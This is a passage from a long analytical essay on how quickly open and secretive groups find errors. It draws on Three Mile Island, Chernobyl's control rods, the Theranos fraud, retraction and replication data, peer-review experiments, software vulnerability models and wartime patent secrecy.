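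The same type of valve had stuck open nine times before at the manufacturer's reactors, but the manufacturer had not told its customers. Even a published warning might not have reached the operators. The President's Commission on the Accident at Three Mile Island found that people without nuclear training sorted the reports from other plants, which could then wait for months on a desk in the training department. Operators had one two-hour class a year on what had gone wrong elsewhere.

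Some of this was company secrecy, but the regulator also had the information and had no commercial reason to withhold it. The two systems differed more after their accidents. Within the year, the American commission published who had received which warning and what they had done with it. After the Leningrad accident, Soviet officials gave other plants the wrong cause. Openness did not prevent the first American disaster, but it made the causes much harder to hide.

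### If the Ignalina result had been public

NIKIET already knew of the effect, but if it had published the Ignalina measurements in a journal early in 1984, readers might have exposed the designers' mistake about its size. It could have published them without revealing how to build a weapon, and some details of the RBMK were already in the open literature. Western analysts recognised the danger within months once they had the rod positions from the accident. In 1984, though, they would have had no explosion to explain, and perhaps few would have looked closely, just as few people checked the published rules for setting the clocks in TETRA radios. INSAG was more optimistic about a proper independent safety review, which it thought would "surely" have brought the faults to light.

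The effect of openness on the repair is harder to predict. Foreign experts could have criticised the rods, but they could not have ordered the Soviet government to replace them. The cheap measures might have come sooner, because the government would have found it awkward to ignore a fault that other countries were discussing.

Publication would have helped the operators most. Brukhanov, the plant director, was on the mailing list, but the warning did not reach the control room in a useful form. An engineer on the night shift could have read a public paper without depending on the director to pass it on. To help them, the paper would also have had to explain that a low margin could make a scram dangerous, which Cherkashov's letter did not do. A frank notice to every RBMK control room could have informed the operators just as well without publication.

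## When the owner profits from not knowing: Theranos and proprietary science

The Soviet designers who left the control rods unchanged had reputations to protect, but they had not raised money from investors. Elizabeth Holmes, who founded the American blood-testing company Theranos in 2003, raised more than $700 million from investors with the help of its president, Ramesh Balwani, according to *Theranos, CEO Holmes, and Former President Balwani Charged With Massive Fraud* (2018), a statement by the SEC, the US financial regulator. In November 2013 Balwani told Holmes that the company had $15 million left. It was spending up to $2 million a week, so it could have run out of money in about eight weeks. Proof that month that its blood tests were unreliable would probably have put it out of business.

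### What Theranos sold and what it hid

Theranos told the public that it could run fast, accurate and cheap tests on a drop of blood from a finger, instead of the tubes of blood that ordinary laboratories draw from a vein. It began selling tests in Walgreens pharmacies in the autumn of 2013. Holmes and Balwani were later convicted of fraud. Judge Nguyen (2025) summarised the evidence in *USA v. Holmes*, the appeals court decision that upheld their convictions. Theranos had developed 300 tests for small samples, but only 12 of them ever ran on its own device, the Edison. It ran other tests on machines from established manufacturers, and had modified some of those machines to accept less blood.

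Holmes testified that these modifications were a trade secret. The law protects a trade secret only while its owner takes reasonable steps to keep it from competitors. According to Fortune's *Theranos founder testifies her deception was for legitimate business reasons* (2021), she said a manufacturer such as Siemens could have stolen the idea. She also said Theranos had told the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) about its switch to testing in a central laboratory, but nobody else, including Walgreens. A former Walgreens official disputed this, saying in an interview reported in Fox Business' *Elizabeth Holmes claps back against serious allegations about Theranos* that the two companies had agreed on the new arrangement.

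Trade secrecy is a weak excuse for withholding information about the machines from Walgreens. A company can show a secret to a partner under a confidentiality agreement without losing its legal protection, and Walgreens does not make blood analysers. The secrecy also concealed how little the Edison could do, which was much more damaging than a clever modification.

Theranos led partners and investors to think they had independent evidence. It invited important visitors to give blood in a room with one of its devices, which then ran a "null protocol" while staff secretly tested some of the samples on other companies' machines. Holmes put the logos of Pfizer and other drug companies on favourable reports and told Walgreens that the reports were those companies' independent validation. Representatives of the drug companies testified that the companies had not validated the technology or allowed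 Theranos to use their logos.

The Theranos board was poorly equipped to notice problems because it had many former officials, such as Henry Kissinger, and few people with a medical or scientific background. In the summer of 2015, Theranos cut the board from 12 members to five, Fortune (2015) reported, and removed a former head of the national public health agency. One of the new members was David Boies, the company's outside lawyer. Before the trial, prosecutors listed false statements to the board among their topics, according to Dark Daily, a news site for the laboratory industry.

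### Who noticed, and when

| When | Who | What they could examine | What they concluded |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2008 | Pfizer | Theranos's answers to technical questions | The answers were evasive |
| By May 2013 | Ian Gibbons, chief scientist | The technology itself | The tests were inaccurate |
| 2013–14 | Laboratory staff | Quality checks on the Edison | The device was unreliable |
| February 2015 | John Ioannidis, Stanford | The medical literature | There was no published evidence |
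| Summer 2015 | Researchers at Mount Sinai | Results from 60 volunteers | Results differed from other laboratories' |
| October 2015 | John Carreyrou, *Wall Street Journal* | Former employees' accounts | The technology did not do what Theranos claimed |
| November 2015 | Federal inspectors | The laboratory and its records | Patients were in "immediate jeopardy" |
| Spring 2016 | Kingshuk Das, new laboratory director | Two years of quality checks | Every Edison result was suspect |

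The staff did not need much skill to see the problem. Before testing patients' blood, a laboratory runs a sample whose true value it already knows, and the machine passes if its answer is close enough. Erika Cheung, who had joined straight from college, testified that about one in four of these checks failed. Suppose that a sound machine would fail 5% of them and that the checks are independent. After 32 checks with eight failures, the odds that the machine is faulty have risen by a factor of

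$$\left(\frac{0.25}{0.05}\right)^{8}\times\left(\frac{0.75}{0.95}\right)^{24}\approx 1{,}300.$$

The 5% is only an illustration, but a busy laboratory can run that many checks quickly. The trial judge compared the Edison to a toaster model that keeps burning the bread, which anyone can tell is faulty.

People with more experience than Cheung agreed with her. Mark Pandori, a laboratory director who had worked in public health, found that the Edisons failed far more often than equipment he knew. Regulators require laboratories to take proficiency tests as a neutral measure of quality. Theranos took them on other companies' machines and then used its own for patients, so the results did not measure the Edison's quality. When staff ran the same tests on both, the results differed widely. Nguyen writes that employees took their concerns to Holmes and Balwani "in real time", and that the two dismissed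 the concerns or blamed something other than the device.

People inside Theranos found the failure early, some apparently before the first Walgreens customer had a finger pricked, but the company did not void the results until 2016. Huddleston (2016) reported in *Theranos Has Thrown Out Two Years of Blood-Test Results* that the company confirmed in May that it had voided every Edison result from 2014 and 2015. Das had reached his conclusion largely from records the laboratory already held, and he told Holmes that the devices "apparently were not performing from the very beginning". She blamed the way the laboratory was run. Secrecy therefore delayed correction by at least two years after staff detected the failure. Meanwhile, one patient received a positive HIV result from Theranos and learned that it was wrong only from two later tests.

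Theranos replied that it had voided or corrected less than 1% of its results (KFF Health News' *Less Than 1 Percent Of Blood Test Results Voided Or Corrected* (2016)). But that percentage covered all the tests it had sold, including those run on ordinary machines, so it is not evidence that the Edison was reliable. A jury convicted Holmes of defrauding investors, but acquitted her of defrauding patients and could not agree on three further counts. Another jury convicted Balwani on every count.

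### What outsiders could find without inside help

For *Stealth research*, Ioannidis (2015) searched the main database of medical papers on 5 January 2015 and found only two by Theranos employees, neither related to the company's tests. Theranos was valued at about $9 billion at the time. Ioannidis used the term "stealth research" for biomedical work that companies announce in the press without submitting it to scientific journals. He could not show that the tests were wrong, only that nobody outside the company had the evidence to judge them.

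Researchers at Mount Sinai in New York evaluated Theranos's blood tests without waiting for the company to publish. In *Evaluation of direct-to-consumer low-volume lab tests in healthy adults*, Kidd, Schadt and Dudley (2016) report that 60 healthy adults in Phoenix took 22 common blood tests from Theranos and from two large conventional laboratories, Quest and LabCorp. Each conventional laboratory ran each test six times per person and Theranos ran it twice, for a total of about 18,500 measurements. The companies did not know about the study, according to MD+DI (2016).

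Theranos reported 12.2% of its measurements as outside the normal range, compared with 8.3% for LabCorp and 7.5% for Quest, according to BioPharma Dive. Kidd and colleagues put the difference at 1.6 times, but that is a ratio of odds; the percentages differ by a factor of about 1.5. Someone taking all 22 tests would get roughly one extra abnormal result from Theranos. Results for 15 of the 22 tests varied significantly between the services. Theranos's cholesterol results were about 9% lower on average (The Scientist's *Inaccurate Cholesterol Tests from Theranos*), so a person with a level of 210 might have seen 191, below the usual warning threshold of 200.

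The study showed that customers could get different answers from Theranos than from its competitors, which was what doctors most needed to know. It did not show that Theranos was wrong each time, because the study had no true values to compare with, and Quest and LabCorp also differed from each other. Most of the variation was within ranges that doctors accept. The study also probably reveals little about the Edison, because Theranos ran general chemistry tests on other companies' machines.

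The volunteers gave blood over five days in the summer of 2015, before Carreyrou's first article. Anyone with a modest budget could have made the same comparison soon after the stores opened, just as Blaze could test the Clipper chip without knowing how its cipher worked. Walgreens had more money than a university department, and its own customers' health was at stake. Trade secrecy did not prevent this kind of check, but for almost two years apparently nobody published one.

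### How doubts stayed inside

Theranos kept its employees' knowledge from spreading partly through nondisclosure agreements, contracts in which employees promise not to reveal the company's information. Most technology companies use them, but they also prevent an employee with doubts from asking a friend at another laboratory whether a failure rate of one in four is normal. Pandori could judge this from his earlier jobs, but Cheung had no earlier laboratory to compare with.

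The contracts mattered more because the company was willing to enforce them. In 2015 its lawyers threatened legal action against Cheung and another former employee, Tyler Shultz, whose grandfather was on the board. That connection had not got the problem fixed, and Shultz had resigned in 2014. The lawyers also pressed Ioannidis to recant or soften his criticism, and told him the company was winning FDA approval (The Stanford Daily). He refused. A Stanford professor who had signed nothing could do so at much less risk than a recent graduate.

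Theranos also divided up the work. Cheung testified that the commercial machines were in a separate upstairs laboratory called the "Dinosaur Lab", and that staff discarded outlying data points, with no rule for choosing them, until quality checks passed (MassDevice). Discarding the worst readings makes any machine look more consistent, so anyone who saw only the final records would have been misled. Theranos replied to some of the accusations by saying that federal inspectors had not found that it cheated in proficiency testing or improperly hid a laboratory. That is a fair reply to those accusations, but the same inspectors found the laboratory dangerous to patients.

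These methods kept the doubts from most people for about two years, then failed because employees talked anyway. Carreyrou said he could not have broken the story without Cheung, Shultz and Adam Rosendorff, a former laboratory director (Dark Daily). The letter from CMS, the federal agency that oversees laboratories, shows that the inspection was partly a response to a complaint. The public got a redacted copy of the inspection report only at the end of March 2016, four months after the inspectors' visit (Fortune (2016)).

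### How little other health start-ups publish

Ioannidis wanted to know whether Theranos was an exception. In 2019 he and two colleagues, Ioana Cristea and Eli Cahan, counted the scientific papers of 47 health companies that had reached a value of at least $1 billion. Eighteen were still private start-ups, and 29 had been sold or listed on a stock exchange. Muoio's *Most digital health unicorns lack peer-reviewed research data* reports that the start-ups had published 425 papers and the other companies 413. About one paper in ten had 50 or more citations, and 22 of the companies had no paper with that many. A company's value was not significantly related to how much it published.

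The count is a rough measure of secrecy and doesn't show whether a company's science is wrong. Ioannidis called the threshold of 50 citations arbitrary, and a young company's papers have had little time to collect them. Oscar Health had no papers, but it sells insurance and has no laboratory device to validate. Enobia had published nothing when a larger company bought it in 2011, but its drug for a rare bone disease later won FDA approval.

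Later studies looked for better evidence than papers. Day, Shah and colleagues (2022), in *Assessing the Clinical Robustness of Digital Health Startups*, counted the clinical trials and FDA filings of 224 American companies. They found none for 44% of the companies and five or more for 20%. Thirty-two companies advertised medical benefits without a single trial or filing. Again, the total had almost no relation to funding. A failed trial adds as much to the total as a successful one, so the total measures how much a company tested, not whether its product worked. In a smaller field, *Top-funded digital health companies offering lifestyle interventions for dementia prevention* found no qualifying evidence for seven of ten companies.

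If investors pay no more for published evidence, a start-up has little reason to spend time on it. *Stealth research* is therefore common, but these studies can't show how often it hides a product that doesn't work. They do suggest that another Theranos would not stand out for its lack of publications.

### Customers, regulators and investors

Most companies develop their products in secret without ending up like Theranos, probably because customers abandon a bad product. This works for phones, because owners soon notice when one fails, but a patient usually can't tell a wrong blood result from a right one and may never take a second test.

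Regulators can check products for customers. A drug company has to convince the FDA with clinical trials before it can sell a drug, which is how Enobia showed that its unpublished drug worked. At the time, laboratories could generally sell tests they had developed themselves without FDA approval, though Theranos said it was voluntarily submitting its tests to the FDA. Its secrecy was more dangerous than a drug company's would have been, because customers were already relying on the results.

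Investors offer a third defence. In MedCity News' *What's behind sky-high valuations of biopharma startups* (2019), Robert Nelsen of ARCH Venture Partners said he prefers his companies to keep their work secret from the public for as long as possible, but never from their investors. His firm sends proposals to scientists it deliberately does not pay, and it turned Theranos down partly because the company was secretive. This looks like a sound way to get independent checks without publishing, but it protected only ARCH, since a firm that quietly declines to invest does not warn the next investor or the patients. Another investor in the same article said most people in the industry take each other at their word.

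Ioannidis doubts that investors can judge the science even when they see it. He told MedCity News (*Health unicorns' valuations often outweigh their body of peer-reviewed research, study finds*, 2019) that as a journal editor, he usually has to rely on specialists to assess papers. He is too confident that peer review would have exposed Theranos early on, because reviewers mostly see what authors choose to send them, and frauds in published science have lasted for many years. But a paper describing the Edison's methods and accuracy would have given other laboratories specific claims to test.

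Some companies publish for commercial advantage. *Metabolic profiling* describes firms that measure large numbers of substances in blood and have made journal articles part of their business strategy, because competitors cannot easily copy or buy independent validation. Ioannidis asks little more of start-ups, perhaps a single well-documented paper, and does not want them to reveal anything that needs protection.

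Private companies also find errors that open science has missed. An investor at the firm Atlas recalls in *Academic bias and biotech failures* that a company spent about $5 million trying to build on its academic founder's results, which nobody could reproduce outside the founder's laboratory. The company had a strong reason to check the results, because it could not make a product from a false one. But it had much less reason to publish the failure, so other scientists may have kept relying on the original work.

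## How fast open communities find errors: the measurements

That biotech company learned that its founder's published results were unreliable only when it tried to build on them. One case can't show whether this is normal. Judging whether closed groups are slow requires comparing them with open ones. Researchers have measured how well open science finds errors by timing retractions, repeating published studies and planting mistakes in manuscripts.

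### From publication to retraction

A retraction is a journal's notice that readers should no longer rely on a paper. *Slaying the Undead* (Joëts and Mignon, 2025) analysed 25,480 retracted research articles. Half of the retractions came within 640 days of publication, and a quarter took more than 1,387 days. A few very late ones, including one after 81 years, raise the average to 1,045 days, or nearly three years.

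Oppenlaender (2026), in *How Ten Publishers Retract Research*, compared 46,087 retractions and found that the median wait before retraction ranged from 41 days at the engineering society IEEE to 1,568 days, or 4.3 years, at PLoS, whose journals are all free to read. The shorter wait doesn't show that IEEE is more careful, because nearly all its retractions were of conference papers and most of the notices give little or no reason. The median also covers only papers that a publisher has retracted, so a publisher that goes back over its old papers and retracts the bad ones will have a longer median than one that never rechecks them. PLoS retracted about 27 papers in every 10,000. Elsevier, the largest of the ten publishers, retracted 4 in every 10,000, with a median wait of 558 days.

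Joëts and Mignon also conclude that subscription journals retract faster than open-access ones, which would count against openness, but their data probably don't identify subscription journals correctly. Only 841 articles, about 3%, are marked as behind a paywall, even though most journals charged for subscriptions for most of the period. The mark may instead show whether the retraction notice itself is free to read.

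These waits include the time to correct an error as well as the time to find it, and correction alone may take most of a year. PubPeer, a website where readers post doubts about published papers, counts 20,784 papers that drew comments there before they were retracted. The median time from first comment to retraction was ten months, according to Retraction Watch's *Publisher to issue corrections to papers with fake references*. *Can news and social media attention reduce the influence of problematic research?* (2025) cites older studies that put the wait at 23 to 24 months for honest mistakes and 28 to 40 months for misconduct, which somebody has a reason to hide.

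People may still rely on a paper after its retraction. *When Collaborative Maintenance Falls Short* (2025) examined Wikipedia's citations of retracted papers and classed 72% as problematic. Editors had added these either before the retraction or afterwards without mentioning it. These citations lasted for a median of 3.7 years, and those to highly cited papers took longer to fix.

### Eighteen years and thirteen days

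In March 2006 *Nature* published a paper on Alzheimer's disease which reported that a particular clump of the protein amyloid-beta, taken from the brains of mice, impaired the memory of young rats. Dennis Selkoe's laboratory in Boston reported in 2008 that it could not find the clump in human brain tissue or spinal fluid. Alzforum's *Sylvain Lesné, Who Found Aβ*56, Accused of Image Manipulation* reports that many other researchers also failed to repeat the findings and that most of them did not publish the failure. Unlike the employees of Theranos, these researchers had not signed agreements that prevented them from disclosing what they found.

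Matthew Schrag, a neuroscientist at Vanderbilt University, was investigating a drug company's research when he noticed complaints on PubPeer about pictures in papers by Sylvain Lesné, the paper's first author. Schrag alerted the US National Institutes of Health in January 2022. *Nature* warned its readers that July, and the retraction followed in June 2024. *Retraction Note* (Lesné, Koh and colleagues, 2024) states that some figures showed signs of "excessive manipulation" and that the authors could not verify the data from their records. Lesné disagreed with the retraction. In 2022 Karen Ashe, who ran the laboratory, had said that her staff still regularly detected the clump in mice.

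The formal process took about two and a half of these 18 years. Some evidence against the finding was public after two years, but almost nobody followed it up. Several Alzheimer's researchers told Alzforum that the paper had not changed the direction of the field, because many other studies pointed to similar clumps. If they are right, few people had a reason to spend months refuting it.

The fast case is a *Lancet* paper published on 22 May 2020 that linked hydroxychloroquine, a malaria drug doctors were trying against COVID-19, to a higher risk of death. Within days scientists were questioning the data on social media, and more than 100 of them signed a letter to the journal, as CIDRAP's *Controversy over data in hydroxychloroquine COVID-19 study grows* reported. The data came from Surgisphere, a little-known company. According to Live Science, three of the paper's authors asked independent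 reviewers to examine the company's database, but the reviewers could not complete the audit, and the three retracted the paper on 4 June, 13 days after publication.

Both papers appeared in leading journals, and outsiders lacked the original data for both. Openness allowed many people to read either paper closely, but only the *Lancet* paper got this attention quickly, because doctors urgently needed to know whether hydroxychloroquine was harming their patients. Even so, the correction did not reach everyone. Joëts and Mignon counted 1,872 citations by February 2025 to what appears to be the *Lancet* paper, though some presumably cite it as a warning.

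### Errors that nobody retracts

The ten publishers Oppenlaender studied have retracted about one publication in a thousand. The share of published results that don't hold up is probably far larger, at least in the social sciences. In *Investigating the replicability of the social and behavioural sciences* (2026), Tyner and colleagues used new data to repeat studies from 164 papers published between 2009 and 2018. Most of their samples were large enough to almost always detect an effect of the original size. They got a statistically significant result in the same direction for 49% of the papers. The median effect, measured as a correlation, was 0.25 in the original studies and 0.10 in the repeated ones.

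The half that failed to replicate were not necessarily wrong, because a replication can fail when the new study differs from the old one in some way that matters. Tyner and colleagues also tested only positive results, which tend to include lucky overestimates, so some decline in effect size was to be expected. They judged success in 13 ways, and the replication rate ranged from 29% to 75%. But the effects shrank in about 80% of the papers where they could be compared, which suggests that effect sizes in the original literature are too large even where the direction is right.

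The project was part of SCORE, a Pentagon-funded programme that began in 2019 and published these results in April 2026, when the papers were roughly seven to seventeen years old. The study did not record whether anyone had challenged the failed claims earlier, so it can't show how long the errors took to find. Still, many readers could probably have picked out the weak claims. In another part of SCORE, groups of people predicted which findings would replicate and were right more than three quarters of the time, according to the Center for Open Science's *Large-Scale Collaboration Releases New Findings on Research Credibility* (2026). Journals rarely collect readers' private doubts after publication, although they are useful evidence.

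SCORE also measured how open this published research was, and found that data were available for only 24% of 600 papers. When the checkers had both the data and the code, they reproduced the reported result precisely for 77% of papers. When they had to rebuild the dataset from public sources, they did so for 11%. Careful researchers may be more willing to share, and rebuilding a dataset introduces differences, so we can't attribute the whole gap to openness. But outsiders who get a different result from a rebuilt dataset can't tell whether the mistake is theirs or the original authors', so they have only weak evidence of an error in the paper.

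### Planted errors

Retractions and replications don't reveal the true number of errors, but experimenters can measure how many errors reviewers find by inserting a known number into a paper. In *What errors do peer reviewers detect*, Schroter, Black and colleagues (2008) sent three test papers to 607 reviewers for the medical journal *BMJ*. Each paper contained nine major and five minor errors of method. The reviewers found an average of 2.58 major errors in the first paper, 2.71 in the second and 3.0 in the third, or 31% overall. Training some of the reviewers between papers made little difference.

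Other experiments had similar results. In a 1998 study described in *The Peer Review Process*, no reviewer found more than five of eight planted errors. In another study, 68% of reviewers failed to notice that a made-up paper's results did not support its conclusions, according to *Perceptions of Conflict of Interest Disclosures among Peer Reviewers*.

In Schroter and colleagues' experiment, reviewers who did not reject a paper found fewer errors than those who did. So the low average was not simply the result of reviewers spotting a fatal flaw and seeing little reason to list the other errors.

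Journals usually ask more than one reviewer. If each finds a given error with probability 0.29, as for the first test paper, and they work independently, three reviewers will together find

$$1-(1-0.29)^3 \approx 64\%$$

of the errors. The real figure is probably lower, because some errors are hard for everyone. Over 60% of the reviewers who rejected a paper noticed that its method of assigning patients to treatments was biased, whereas reviewers were particularly poor at spotting errors about the context of a study.

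These experiments are better evidence that a few expert readers miss many errors than that a large public would. Peer reviewers work in confidence, before publication, and usually without the data, so they resemble a small closed group. Their detection rate of 31% is also close to the median of 30% for software inspections.

### Anderson's argument about software

Software is the nearest thing to a controlled comparison, because open and closed programs do similar jobs and people attack both. Open-source software comes with its source code, the text that programmers write, while closed software comes only in the form that a computer runs. Supporters of open source argue that people find more flaws when more of them can read the code, while opponents reply that attackers can read it too.

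In 2002 the Cambridge computer scientist Ross Anderson, in *Security in Open versus Closed Systems*, argued that under ideal conditions these effects cancel out. Suppose that testers come across bug *i* at a rate of E_i per hour of testing. The chance that it is still there after t hours is e^(−E_i t), and the rate at which all the remaining bugs cause failures is

$$E(t)=\sum_i E_i\,e^{-E_i t}\approx\frac{K}{t},$$

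where K depends on how good the code was to begin with. Testers find the easy bugs first, and those that remain are harder and harder to find. For a wide range of large programs, the total therefore falls only in proportion to the time spent testing. To get a program that runs for 10,000 hours between failures, somebody has to test it for about that long.

Suppose hiding the source code makes every bug λ times harder to find. (Anderson cites estimates of 3 to 5 for mature systems.) Take K = 1, λ = 5 and 10,000 hours of testing. If everyone can read the source, an attacker needs about 10,000 hours to find the next flaw. If nobody can, testers find only as many bugs in 10,000 hours as they would in 2,000 hours with the source. An attacker with the source would then need about 2,000 hours to find the next flaw, but without it the search takes five times as long, or about 10,000 hours again.

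| Who can read the source | Attacker's expected time to find a flaw |
|---|---|
| Testers and attackers | 10,000 hours |
| Neither | 10,000 hours |
| Testers only | 50,000 hours |
| Attackers only | 2,000 hours |

The third row shows the advantage a company hopes to gain by keeping its source code secret. Anderson doubted that this advantage would last, because a popular product soon has tens of thousands of outside testers who, even without the source code, together do far more testing than the staff did. The last row shows the danger for a secret cipher such as TEA1 if a spy agency obtains its design.

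The tie depends on strong assumptions, which Anderson spelled out in *Open and Closed Systems are Equivalent (that is, in an ideal world)*. There must be many bugs, they must be independent, people must find them at random, and somebody must fix each one as soon as it is found. The last condition fails most obviously. IBM once fixed bugs in its mainframe software only the eighth time customers reported them. Anderson's team gave one company nine months' notice before publishing a flaw, and the company spent the whole time arguing about which department was to blame. He thought many vendors would do little without the threat of publication, which favours openness.

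Other departures favour attackers whether the source is open or not. If a program has a million bugs, each of which takes a billion hours to find on average, an attacker who needs only one will find it in about 1,000 hours. A defender who spends a million hours will remove about 1,000 bugs, which leaves a 99.9% chance that the attacker's bug is still there.

The argument also applies only where an enemy is looking for the error. At Chernobyl, physical conditions in the reactor triggered the fault, and keeping the control rod design secret did not make that any less likely. In such cases secrecy slows the people who would fix an error without hindering any attacker, so openness has the advantage.

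### What the records of software flaws show

The ideal study would follow a program that had split into an open and a closed version, as Anderson proposed, but the existing evidence is less direct. In *Is finding security holes a good idea?*, Rescorla could not rule out that people find flaws in a given program at a constant rate for years, in which case fixing them hardly improves it. He saw no convincing decline in the rate for Windows NT and Solaris, which were closed, or for FreeBSD, which was open. This roughly fits Anderson's tie, though three programs are a small sample and nobody knows how hard people searched each one.

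In *Milk or Wine* (2006), Ozment and Schechter asked whether software gets better or worse with age. They traced 140 flaws reported over seven and a half years in OpenBSD, an open operating system whose developers had always made security a priority. Of these flaws, 87 were already in the code when the study period began. The rate at which people reported these older flaws fell slowly. Half of them lasted at least another 2.6 years, even though anyone could read the code and the developers had already checked it thoroughly. In *Does OpenBSD and Firefox's Security Improve with Time?*, Shi, Zou and colleagues later extended the record to 22 years and found that OpenBSD had continued to improve.

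Such studies miss the flaws that somebody has found and kept secret. *Zero Days, Thousands of Nights*, which Ablon co-wrote for RAND, an American research institute, draws on a private collection of more than 200 of these. A zero-day vulnerability is a flaw that the software's maker has had no time to fix, usually because the maker doesn't know about it. Ablon's 2017 *Bug Collisions Meet Government Vulnerability Disclosure* reported that such flaws stayed out of public view for an average of 6.9 years. In a typical year, outsiders independently found and disclosed about 5.7% of them.

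These two figures don't fit a single steady rate, since a constant risk of 5.7% a year would give an average life of more than 17 years. Ablon warned that the percentage varies a lot with the length of the period examined. Either way, the owners of these flaws were years ahead of the public. But the collection can't show that closed groups are generally faster, because it leaves out the flaws that outsiders found first. Lawfare's *Adding Data to the VEP Debate* adds that the collection was small and possibly unusual. It also notes that the study counted public disclosures, while the greater worry is that a rival agency finds the same flaw and also keeps it secret.

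All these rates describe human searchers, but by 2026 AI systems were also searching for flaws, so 5.7% a year is a poor guide to the chance that somebody else will find a flaw today. In Anderson's model, a tool that makes everyone five times faster has the same effect as opening the source, so neither side gains in the long run. In the short run, old programs are at risk because people tested them before the tool existed, and attackers can now search five times faster. With the numbers above, the attacker's 10,000 hours fall to 2,000 unless the defenders run the tool first and install the repairs in time. Faster detection also makes correction more likely to be the slowest step, since people still have to check the reports and users still have to update.

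### When less communication helps

Kevin Zollman, a philosopher of science, showed in *The Communication Structure of Epistemic Communities* (2007) that sharing results can hinder finding errors. In his computer model, scientists choose between an old treatment, whose success rate they know, and a new one that may be better or worse. Each starts with a random opinion, tries whichever treatment seems better, and tells their contacts the results. Everyone then updates their beliefs by the rules of probability.

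In Zollman's simulations, sparsely connected groups of scientists settled on the right answer more often than fully connected ones, but they took longer. Suppose a new treatment is better than the old one but does badly in the first few trials. If everybody hears about these trials, everybody may go back to the old treatment. Then nobody collects the data that would expose the mistake, so it becomes permanent. If the scientists form a ring and each hears only from two neighbours, the bad results spread slowly, and someone is more likely to keep testing the new treatment long enough to find out that it works.

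Sarah Rosenstock, Justin Bruner and Cailin O'Connor replied in *In Epistemic Networks, Is Less Really More?* (2017) that less communication helps only under narrow conditions. They varied the model's settings and found a clear benefit only when the problem was hard, with few scientists, little data and two treatments of nearly equal quality.

A rough calculation shows why. Suppose the old treatment cures 50% of patients and a scientist tries the new one on 1,000 people. If the new treatment's true cure rate is 50.1%, there is a 47% chance that fewer than half recover, which makes it look worse than the old one. At 51%, the chance is 26%, and at 55% it is below one in a thousand. When the difference is large, early results rarely mislead, so sharing them with everyone gets people to the right answer sooner.

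Even where Zollman's effect holds, it gives limited support to secrecy. The scientists in his model report honestly to their neighbours, and good results eventually spread around the ring, whereas a sealed laboratory may never pass on its results. In a later paper, Zollman showed that stubborn scientists can protect a fully connected group in much the same way, because they keep testing an idea after the others have given up. This supports Mitroff's view of the moon scientists who clung to their own theories. A field that worries about settling too early could therefore pay some people to pursue unpopular ideas and still publish everything.

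### Patents under secrecy orders

The best measurement of the effect of secrecy itself comes from American patents. During the Second World War, the US Patent Office issued secrecy orders on about 11,200 patent applications in fields such as radar, electronics and synthetic materials. An order stopped the application and barred the inventor from disclosing the invention or filing for a patent abroad. The government lifted nearly all the orders when the war ended.

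The economist Daniel Gross used this episode in *The Consequences of Invention Secrecy* (2019) to compare inventions and technical fields that the orders affected with others that they did not. Affected firms moved their later patenting away from those fields, and the shift lasted until at least 1960. The orders also held back commercial use of the inventions and reduced later work based on them, but they seem to have kept sensitive technology out of public view. The comparison is imperfect because officials chose the inventions that mattered most to the war, and demand for those may have changed more than demand for others when the war ended.

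Gross measured follow-on work by counting later patents, which can't show whether a secret radar circuit had a fault or how long the fault lasted. But trying to build on a result is one of the main ways to find out that it is wrong, as the biotech company discovered, so faults probably last longer in inventions that fewer people build on.

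## Which closed successes and failures we get to hear about

Gross could study the wartime patents because the government lifted nearly all the secrecy orders together, on good and bad inventions alike. Most secret work comes out piecemeal, if at all, and whoever releases it usually has a reason. Some cases are therefore more likely than others to become known, and this selection effect makes counting famous cases a poor way to judge whether closed groups find their errors quickly or slowly.

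An agency can reveal a success when doing so makes it look good or no longer does harm, as GCHQ did in 1997 with public-key cryptography. Failures mostly become public against the owner's wishes, through an explosion, a court case or a leak. Errors that a closed group catches quietly or never catches leave almost no trace. The quiet catches would count in favour of closed groups and the missed errors against them, so we can't tell whether the missing cases would make closed groups look better or worse.

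### A worked example

Suppose closed groups have had 100 successes, in which they caught a serious error early, and 100 failures, in which they caught it late or never. If 30% of the successes and 10% of the failures become known, outsiders hear of 30 successes and 10 failures. They will think that closed groups succeed three times as often as they fail, although the two are equally common. Suppose instead that the failures end in disasters, which are hard to hide, so that 30% of the failures become known but only 10% of the successes do. Outsiders then hear of 10 successes and 30 failures, and will think that closed groups fail three times as often as they succeed.

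Historians have to work backwards from the known cases. If s is the chance that a success becomes known and f the chance that a failure does, then

$$\frac{\text{all successes}}{\text{all failures}}=\frac{\text{known successes}}{\text{known failures}}\times\frac{f}{s}.$$

Nobody knows f or s, and the answer depends heavily on them. Each case in the table starts from 30 known successes and 10 known failures.

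| Successes that become known | Failures that become known | All successes and failures | True ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30% | 10% | 100 and 100 | 1 to 1 |
| 20% | 20% | 150 and 50 | 3 to 1 |
| 10% | 30% | 300 and 33 | 9 to 1 |

If open groups succeed three times as often as they fail, closed groups are worse than open ones in the top row, equal in the middle row and better in the bottom row. If we could plausibly be three times as likely to hear about a closed success as a closed failure, or the reverse, the known cases have to be more lopsided than three to one before we can even tell which outcome is more common. The chance of hearing about each outcome also varies by field. A reactor explosion is very hard to hide, while a spy agency that breaks a foreign cipher will try to keep the cipher's failure secret.

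The same problem affects estimates of detection lag. Suppose a closed group catches half its errors within a month and the other half after five years. If 1% of the quick catches and 20% of the slow ones become known, about 95% of the errors that outsiders hear about will have lasted five years. The Mark 14 torpedo and the Chernobyl control rods may be typical of closed work, or they may be the slow cases that became public.

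Open science looks worse than it should because its results are public, so when somebody finds an error, the correction is usually public too. If an open field and a secret one each find 100 errors in finished work, and the public learns of 90 from the open field and 10 from the secret one, the open field will look nine times as careless. Open science also has hidden errors. Most of the researchers who failed to repeat the 2006 Alzheimer's findings did not publish the failure, and a mistake that a university scientist catches before publication is as invisible to the public as one in a weapons laboratory.

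### How much is hidden

In the best-known attempt to measure the classified literature, Galison estimated in 2004 that it was five to ten times as large as the open literature in libraries.

| Measure | Classified | Open | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pages added in a year | 250 million, US government | 60 million, Harvard's libraries | About 4 to 1 |
| Pages held | 7.5 to 8 billion | 7.5 billion, Library of Congress | About 1 to 1 |
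| People | 4 million with a US clearance | 500,000 US college professors | 8 to 1 |

Only the number of people falls within Galison's range. The yearly additions come close, but the holdings are about equal. His estimate of the classified holdings is shaky because it assumes that the government classified 330 million pages a year for 25 years. He granted that the total would halve if the rate had grown steadily from zero. He also tried to check the total by cost. The government spent $5.5 billion a year on protecting secrets, and the Department of Energy spent about $0.30 per document, which gives about 18 billion documents, not the 7.5 billion pages he reported. Galison admitted that experts disagreed by several orders of magnitude.

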